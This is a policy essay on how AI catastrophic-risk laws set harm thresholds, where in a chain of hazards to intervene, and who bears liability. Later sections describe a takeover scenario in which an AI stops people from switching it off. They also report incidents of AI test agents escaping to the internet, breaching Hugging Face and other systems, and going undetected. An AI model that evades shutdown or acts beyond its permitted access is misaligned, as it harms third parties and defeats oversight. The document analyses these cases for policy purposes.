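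The first version of New York's law would have covered fewer cascades. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a chain has four steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, the final harm has a probability of only about 6%. It is hardly a probable consequence of the first step, even if it could not have happened without the model. The replacement test is whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

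The rewrite also lowered the number of casualties that define a catastrophe. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gives the earlier figure as 100 deaths. The final law therefore defines harm more broadly than the earlier bill, but its duties are mostly about disclosure. The earlier bill would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

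### Whether probability estimates changed the text

California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) supports that earlier bill by citing a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a one-sentence statement on extinction signed by leading researchers and executives, and endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its discussion of existential risk gives no probability.

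Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, gave a more specific argument for the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The largest models at the time had used about 10²⁵. Safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities, so he thought it prudent to test substantially larger models. But President Biden's executive order on AI had already used the same threshold, so Wiener might have chosen it even without the test results.

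In the first version of SB 1047, a developer could avoid most duties by showing that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Industry groups objected that nobody could judge a model before training it. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but thought evaluators would find it extremely hard to tell whether a model could cause US$500 million of damage, the threshold for cyberattacks.

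By June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was proposing to abolish the exemption. Its *SB 1047* describes amendments that would ban the release of models with an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm and require outside audits from 2028. The committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause such harm, and accepted that models above the threshold might be harmless. It gave no figure for what would make a risk unreasonable.

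In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of their use, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then commissioned a working group, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, and attention to marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines.

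The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces several parts of the new bill to the working group's report. For example, the group recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and the law also lets members of the public report incidents. This is the clearest direct use of research in the record, but the report influenced the design of the law more than the decision to have one. Wiener already wanted to regulate these models before the report existed, and the veto of his earlier bill would probably have pushed him towards a milder one anyway.

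Lawmakers later made SB 53 milder still by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from US$100 million to US$500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from US$10 million to US$1 million. The committee says these changes addressed opponents' concerns, but it does not estimate how much any of them would raise or lower the risk.

The committee cited the International AI Safety Report, by nearly 100 experts, on the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early may pass unnecessary measures, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. This use of research was conceptual, because the report helped legislators think about how to decide under uncertainty but gave them no basis for choosing between a threshold of 50 deaths and one of 500.

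Some of the experts who signed the open letters had estimated the probability of catastrophe, and those estimates may have influenced legislators in private. But the reasons lawmakers published for changing the text concern workability, cost and capability, and none depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.

### Why laws fix the size of a harm and not its probability

A court can measure the deaths and damage from an event afterwards, but it cannot check the event's probability the same way, because very unlikely catastrophes sometimes happen and likely ones sometimes don't. A prosecutor who accused a company of running a 0.2% risk when the limit was 0.1% would have to defend an estimate that no evidence could prove or disprove.

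Not specifying a probability also makes agreement easier. Legislators who disagree about whether the risk is tiny or large can still vote to require reports of incidents that kill more than 50 people, but they would be unlikely to agree on a maximum probability. Words such as "reasonable" and "foreseeable" let courts and regulators adjust the standard as evidence improves.

American courts already have a test that weighs probability in accident cases. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Courts seldom do this calculation with numbers, even for ordinary accidents.

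The drawback of this flexibility is that companies can apply very different standards. Suppose two developers both estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. If one considers any risk above 1 in 10,000 "material" and the other sets the level at 1 in 100, only the first will treat the model as a catastrophic risk.

The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* similarly objected that an earlier version of New York's bill gave no probability thresholds for an "unreasonable risk" and so left nearly every important decision to state agencies. The final law uses the term "material" instead, which is no more exact.

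A single harm threshold also treats very different catastrophes alike. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 60 deaths is an expected loss of 0.06 lives, while the same chance of human extinction is an expected loss of about 8 million lives among people alive today. Both are catastrophic risks under California's law, which does not itself require stronger safeguards against extinction. A legislature could correct this by adding higher tiers of harm with stricter duties, without setting any probabilities.

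Touzet and colleagues propose a framework that uses probabilities. Regulators would require developers to model the risks, including how events depend on one another. Independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits they had set in advance before certifying a system for release.

That framework would work better for ransomware attacks, which leave records, than for loss of control, where a developer could get under the limit by changing a single guess. For the rarest risks, lawmakers would do better to require companies to publish an estimate, its range and the assumptions behind it, without making release depend on the estimate. Regulators could then see where the companies' assumptions differed, and companies would have less reason to distort their estimates.

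### What experts thought would work

RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy which legal measures would give developers good reasons to prevent a catastrophe. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) reports the results for 11 categories of measure. The study used the Delphi method: the experts answered the same questions in three rounds in January and February 2025, and could revise their views after seeing the group's answers.

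The experts doubted that most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and they became more sceptical about feasibility by the last round. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the two most promising categories. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what last. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

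These ratings are a poor guide to which measures would reduce risk the most. An expert could believe that mandatory audits would work very well and still rate them poorly because Congress would not pass them. The removal of audits from SB 53 later that year fits the panel's judgement about politics, but it is not evidence of whether audits work.

California's law combines the kinds of measure the panel liked most and least. Companies write their own standards, and the state can fine them for violations. Romanosky and colleagues also recommend legal protection for outside researchers who look for dangerous flaws. Such protection would help regulators whichever approach they chose, because none of the three laws can work well if only the company knows what its model can do.

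### The US arrangement for testing models before release

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not restored until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

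A voluntary framework for AI developers is arguably not licensing, because no law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. A developer can decline to take part without breaking the law, whereas a nuclear operator cannot legally start a reactor without a licence.

However, a developer that has seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market for 19 days has good reason to offer early access and to delay a release when officials ask. Lawfare's description seems right on this point, because the government can stop a release and companies know it, even though the order uses the word "voluntary".

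The arrangement also lacks the public standard that a formal licensing system normally provides. A reactor developer can read the NRC's requirements before designing anything. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the AI framework, according to "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (The Information, November 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials apply a capability threshold, estimate probabilities or decide case by case, or whether any risk research influenced the decision to withdraw Anthropic's models.

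Early access could still improve safety more than the state laws do. Government testers can examine a model before the public can use it, while California's law mainly requires the developer to publish its own summary by the day of release. In 30 days, testers may be able to find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, but they would need much longer to work out the cascading effects on hospitals, water supplies and banks.

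### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (The Next Web, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

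A common limit would ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic gave as a reason for weakening its own commitments. But it would have to cover Anthropic's competitors, and several of the most important did not sign. The governments and companies that did sign would also have had to agree on a number, and no legislature has yet done so even for its own territory.

The shared alerts may prove more useful than the promise of testing. Nuclear and banking regulators use shared records of small failures, but AI has few such records. If signatories describe incidents in enough detail, researchers could begin to measure how often one failure leads to another. The testing promise is much weaker because the Call doesn't specify who decides when outside testing is "appropriate". A company that never found it appropriate could still claim to have kept the promise.

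## Choosing where in a chain to intervene and who is responsible

The AI laws in Europe, California and New York put most of their duties on developers, who are at the start of the chain. Cascade models usually show many later places to act. Chin recommends mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm partly because each step may have its own safeguard. But researchers who draw such maps rarely name the body that should act at each step or work out which step should be funded.

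### Three ways to spend the same money

In the earlier example, hazard A has a 5% chance of happening within ten years and hazard B a 20% chance of following it. Together they would kill 10 million people, an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. Suppose that B, like the landslide, has only a 2% chance if A does not happen. A government can spend US$100 billion in one of three ways:

- Make A rarer, cutting its chance from 5% to 3%. On the hillside, this would mean preventing fires.
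- Weaken the link, removing two-thirds of the extra risk of B that A creates. The chance of B after A falls from 20% to 8%. On the hillside, this would mean replanting burned slopes.
- Reduce the damage, so that the two hazards together kill 5 million people. On the hillside, this would mean building a second road for rescuers.

The table shows how many expected deaths each option prevents if the true chance of B after A is something other than 20%.

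| Chance of B after A | Make A rarer | Weaken the link | Reduce the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no link) | 4,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 26,700 | 25,000 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| 40% | 80,000 | 126,700 | 100,000 |

Weakening the link is the best option if the chance of B after A is above 8%, and the worst if it is below 5%. An official who wanted to limit the worst possible mistake would still choose to weaken the link. If there turned out to be no link, that choice would have prevented 5,000 fewer deaths than reducing the damage. But if the chance of B after A were 40%, reducing the damage would prevent about 27,000 fewer deaths than weakening the link.

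The ranking also depends on what else each option prevents. If A always kills another 1 million people before B can follow, making A rarer prevents 20,000 more deaths in every row. Making A rarer is then the best option if the chance of B is below 20%, and ties with weakening the link at 20%. An analyst who modelled only the combined disaster would have ranked it last at 20%.

A government can also divide its money. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, usually recommend this for extinction risks. They distinguish prevention, which makes a catastrophe less likely, from response, which keeps it from becoming global, and resilience, which keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Humanity dies out only if all three fail:

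chance of extinction = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes global × chance that it then kills everyone

Halving any of the three factors halves the total risk. *Defense in depth* explains that the size of the factor makes no difference, so a cut from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth as much as a cut from 20% to 10%. Dividing the money among the layers makes sense because the first measures in each layer usually achieve the most. Suppose the first US$100 billion spent on a layer halves its factor, the second cuts what remains by a quarter and the third by an eighth. Spending US$300 billion on one layer would leave 33% of the original risk, while spending US$100 billion on each of the three would leave 12.5%.

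This rule applies only to extinction. A government that also wants to avoid lesser catastrophes should put more into prevention, because many people may already have died by the time response and resilience matter.

### Strengthening what every disaster would strain

The table leaves out benefits in other disasters. Suppose the government reduces the damage by building emergency food stores, which would also halve the deaths from hazard C, an unrelated disaster with a 1% chance of killing 5 million people. That would prevent another 25,000 expected deaths. If the chance of B after A is 20%, the food stores would then prevent 75,000 expected deaths in total, more than either alternative.

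Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, looked for such shared protections in 152 documents on threats including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, solar storms, cyberattacks and pandemics. The four factors that came up most often were geographical isolation, self-sufficiency (especially in food), good government, and decentralisation. Industry helps too, since breweries and paper mills could switch to making food. *Extinction of the human species* adds that a civilisation able to deal with lesser catastrophes would be better prepared for a threat to its survival.

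However, the factors can conflict. Jehn and colleagues found no place that is resilient against every threat. Australia came closest, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. The evidence is also uneven, because they included a factor if even one document linked it to resilience, including on purely theoretical grounds.

Spending on resilience can also shift costs from the people who create a hazard to others. Suppose a company's activity causes A. At US$10 million per death, the expected damage is US$1 trillion, and taxpayer-funded food stores would halve it. The company would pay nothing towards the stores, and if it were liable for the damage, its expected bill would fall by half. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI similarly objects that people who use the internet should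 not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

This is a good argument about who should pay for the food stores, but a weak reason not to build them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the people who create a risk often have the most power to reduce it, though almost anyone could help. A government could build the stores and charge the company for its share. There is nobody to charge for a volcano, so the public has to pay.

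### Sudden takeover or gradual decline

Hazards A and B are events with a beginning and an end. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that an AI catastrophe could also develop without any single event that people would recognise as the cause.

Most writers on existential risk from AI have described what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which an AI far more capable than people abruptly causes a disaster that ends humanity or its prospects. In the standard thought experiment, someone tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over factories and power supplies and stops anyone from switching it off.

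Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms caused by many AI systems. Over the years, the harms weaken economies and institutions until a shock they could once have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

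Rules based on the size of an event could miss most of this. California's law counts only harm from a single incident, so 60 incidents that each killed five people would not count as a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework leaves out harms that are both gradual and reversible. According to Chin, the leading companies' tests typically cover weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, but not gradual loss of control.

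The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, since it covers harmful manipulation and compounding effects, but each company assesses only its own models. The UK's analysis of chronic risks fits the problem better, because officials have to consider how slow changes could worsen sudden disasters. Kasirzadeh wants central control of the most advanced AI for decisive risk, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data for accumulative risk.

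Probably no one can measure accumulative risk well enough for such a network to act on it. Kasirzadeh replies that the idea's complexity is an advantage because it leads people to monitor how harms interact. But an accurate description of a complex process can still be useless for deciding when to intervene. Nobody has a common unit for measuring lost jobs, fake videos and surveillance, and Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to future research.

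Even with a common unit, small measurement errors would matter. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of 100 units. AI incidents wear away 5 units of that capacity a year, and institutions repair 4. After 40 years the society can absorb only 60 units, so a shock of 70, which it would survive today, would break it. If institutions repaired all 5 units, its capacity would stay at 100. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to measure the rate of repair to within 20%, because 40 years without a collapse would be consistent with both.

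The story is also a poor test of the idea. Blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is unclear how much the earlier harms contributed. Kasirzadeh cites Covid-19 as evidence that a local crisis can now spread worldwide. The pandemic did spread, but civilisation did not collapse, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

There is better evidence that weak institutions make shocks worse. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues cite research in which trust in government and low corruption predicted how well countries did early in the pandemic. If AI reduces that trust, accumulative risk deserves attention even though nobody can quantify it yet. The alerts promised in the Paris Call could be a cheap way to start, if they covered small incidents too.

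### Harms that cross agencies, firms and borders

On the hillside, a forest service would prevent fires and a roads department would build the second road. Replanting burned slopes might be nobody's job, because the foresters may count only fires and the landslide experts may monitor only the ground. Agencies can easily neglect the link between two hazards, even when it is the best place to spend money.

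Several firms can also create the same hazard. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together on 12 November 2026 to halt further development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents.

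Suing all five companies avoids restraining one while its rivals continue, but the court would still have to decide what each company did wrong. Australia also has little say over how a Californian company tests its models, although a California court order that made the tests safer would protect Australian databases too.

Legal responsibility often depends on what was foreseeable. In accident cases, a company usually has to pay only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have expected. Later steps in a cascade are harder to foresee. A developer might expect an escaped AI agent to break into a computer but not expect that the computer controls a hospital's power supply.

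Risk models can change what counts as foreseeable. A company that has mapped how its laboratory work could put people in hospital can hardly claim later that nobody could have predicted the harm. A careful company therefore has a reason to prevent it, but cautious lawyers also have a reason to discourage such modelling. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that the threat of blame helps to prevent disasters but often leads people to conceal risks. If every developer had to publish its risk models, a company would gain less by staying ignorant.

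### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Public nuisance law concerns interference with rights that a community shares, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Neither law requires a minimum number of deaths, so California could sue even though Hugging Face reported only that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

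The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, deliberately left out safeguards during testing, and missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. To support its case, the state also cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the company has made for nearly a decade.

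Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. The company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as reported by Xinhua.

OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company called the incident "unprecedented" when announcing it. It says it has since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions. It has also promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access.

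OpenAI's reply helps it on fairness but hurts it on foreseeability, because an attack of this general kind was easier to foresee if every major laboratory had identified the problem before July. The state's argument also has a weakness, because warnings look clearer after an accident. Someone can know that a model might escape without knowing that a particular test was likely to end in an attack on another company. The court will have to decide how specific a warning must be, which it can do without calculating a probability.

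OpenAI may not be able to defend itself by blaming its agents for the Hugging Face breach. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relied on this law when it sued OpenAI in September. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the non-profit's allegation that the company had known its agents were out of control. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". A company can still dispute what it could have foreseen.

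The fines could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The state is seeking US$2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be US$400,000. If each of a million misled customers counted as one, it would be US$5 billion. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and is asking for court orders requiring it to change its practices. Such orders would reduce the risk at its source and make the company pay for the change, but they would not bind its competitors.

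### Signs that a plan will fail

A plan based on a cascade model is likely to fail if no one has the job of carrying it out. A pledge that "the government will strengthen resilience", for example, does not assign a forester to replant a slope. Each measure needs a named body with a budget and the legal power to act. If two agencies share the work, one of them should have to report on whether it was done.

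Another bad sign is a measure that nobody has tied to a step in the chain. Its supporters should be able to say whether it makes A rarer, weakens the link or reduces the damage, and roughly by how much. A new committee, for example, might do any of these, but its supporters need to explain how.

Agencies may also count the same benefit twice. If the chance of B after A is 20%, the three options in the table would prevent 40,000, 60,000 and 50,000 deaths if each were adopted alone. Three agencies that each claimed credit for one option would report a total of 150,000 deaths prevented, which is more than the expected toll of 100,000. Adopting all three would prevent 88,000 deaths, because the options would prevent some of the same deaths.

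Finally, a plan can become outdated without anyone noticing. If new research put the chance of B after A at 4%, weakening the link between them would go from the best option to the worst. A government that had not scheduled a review or decided in advance which findings would change the plan could keep funding it for years.
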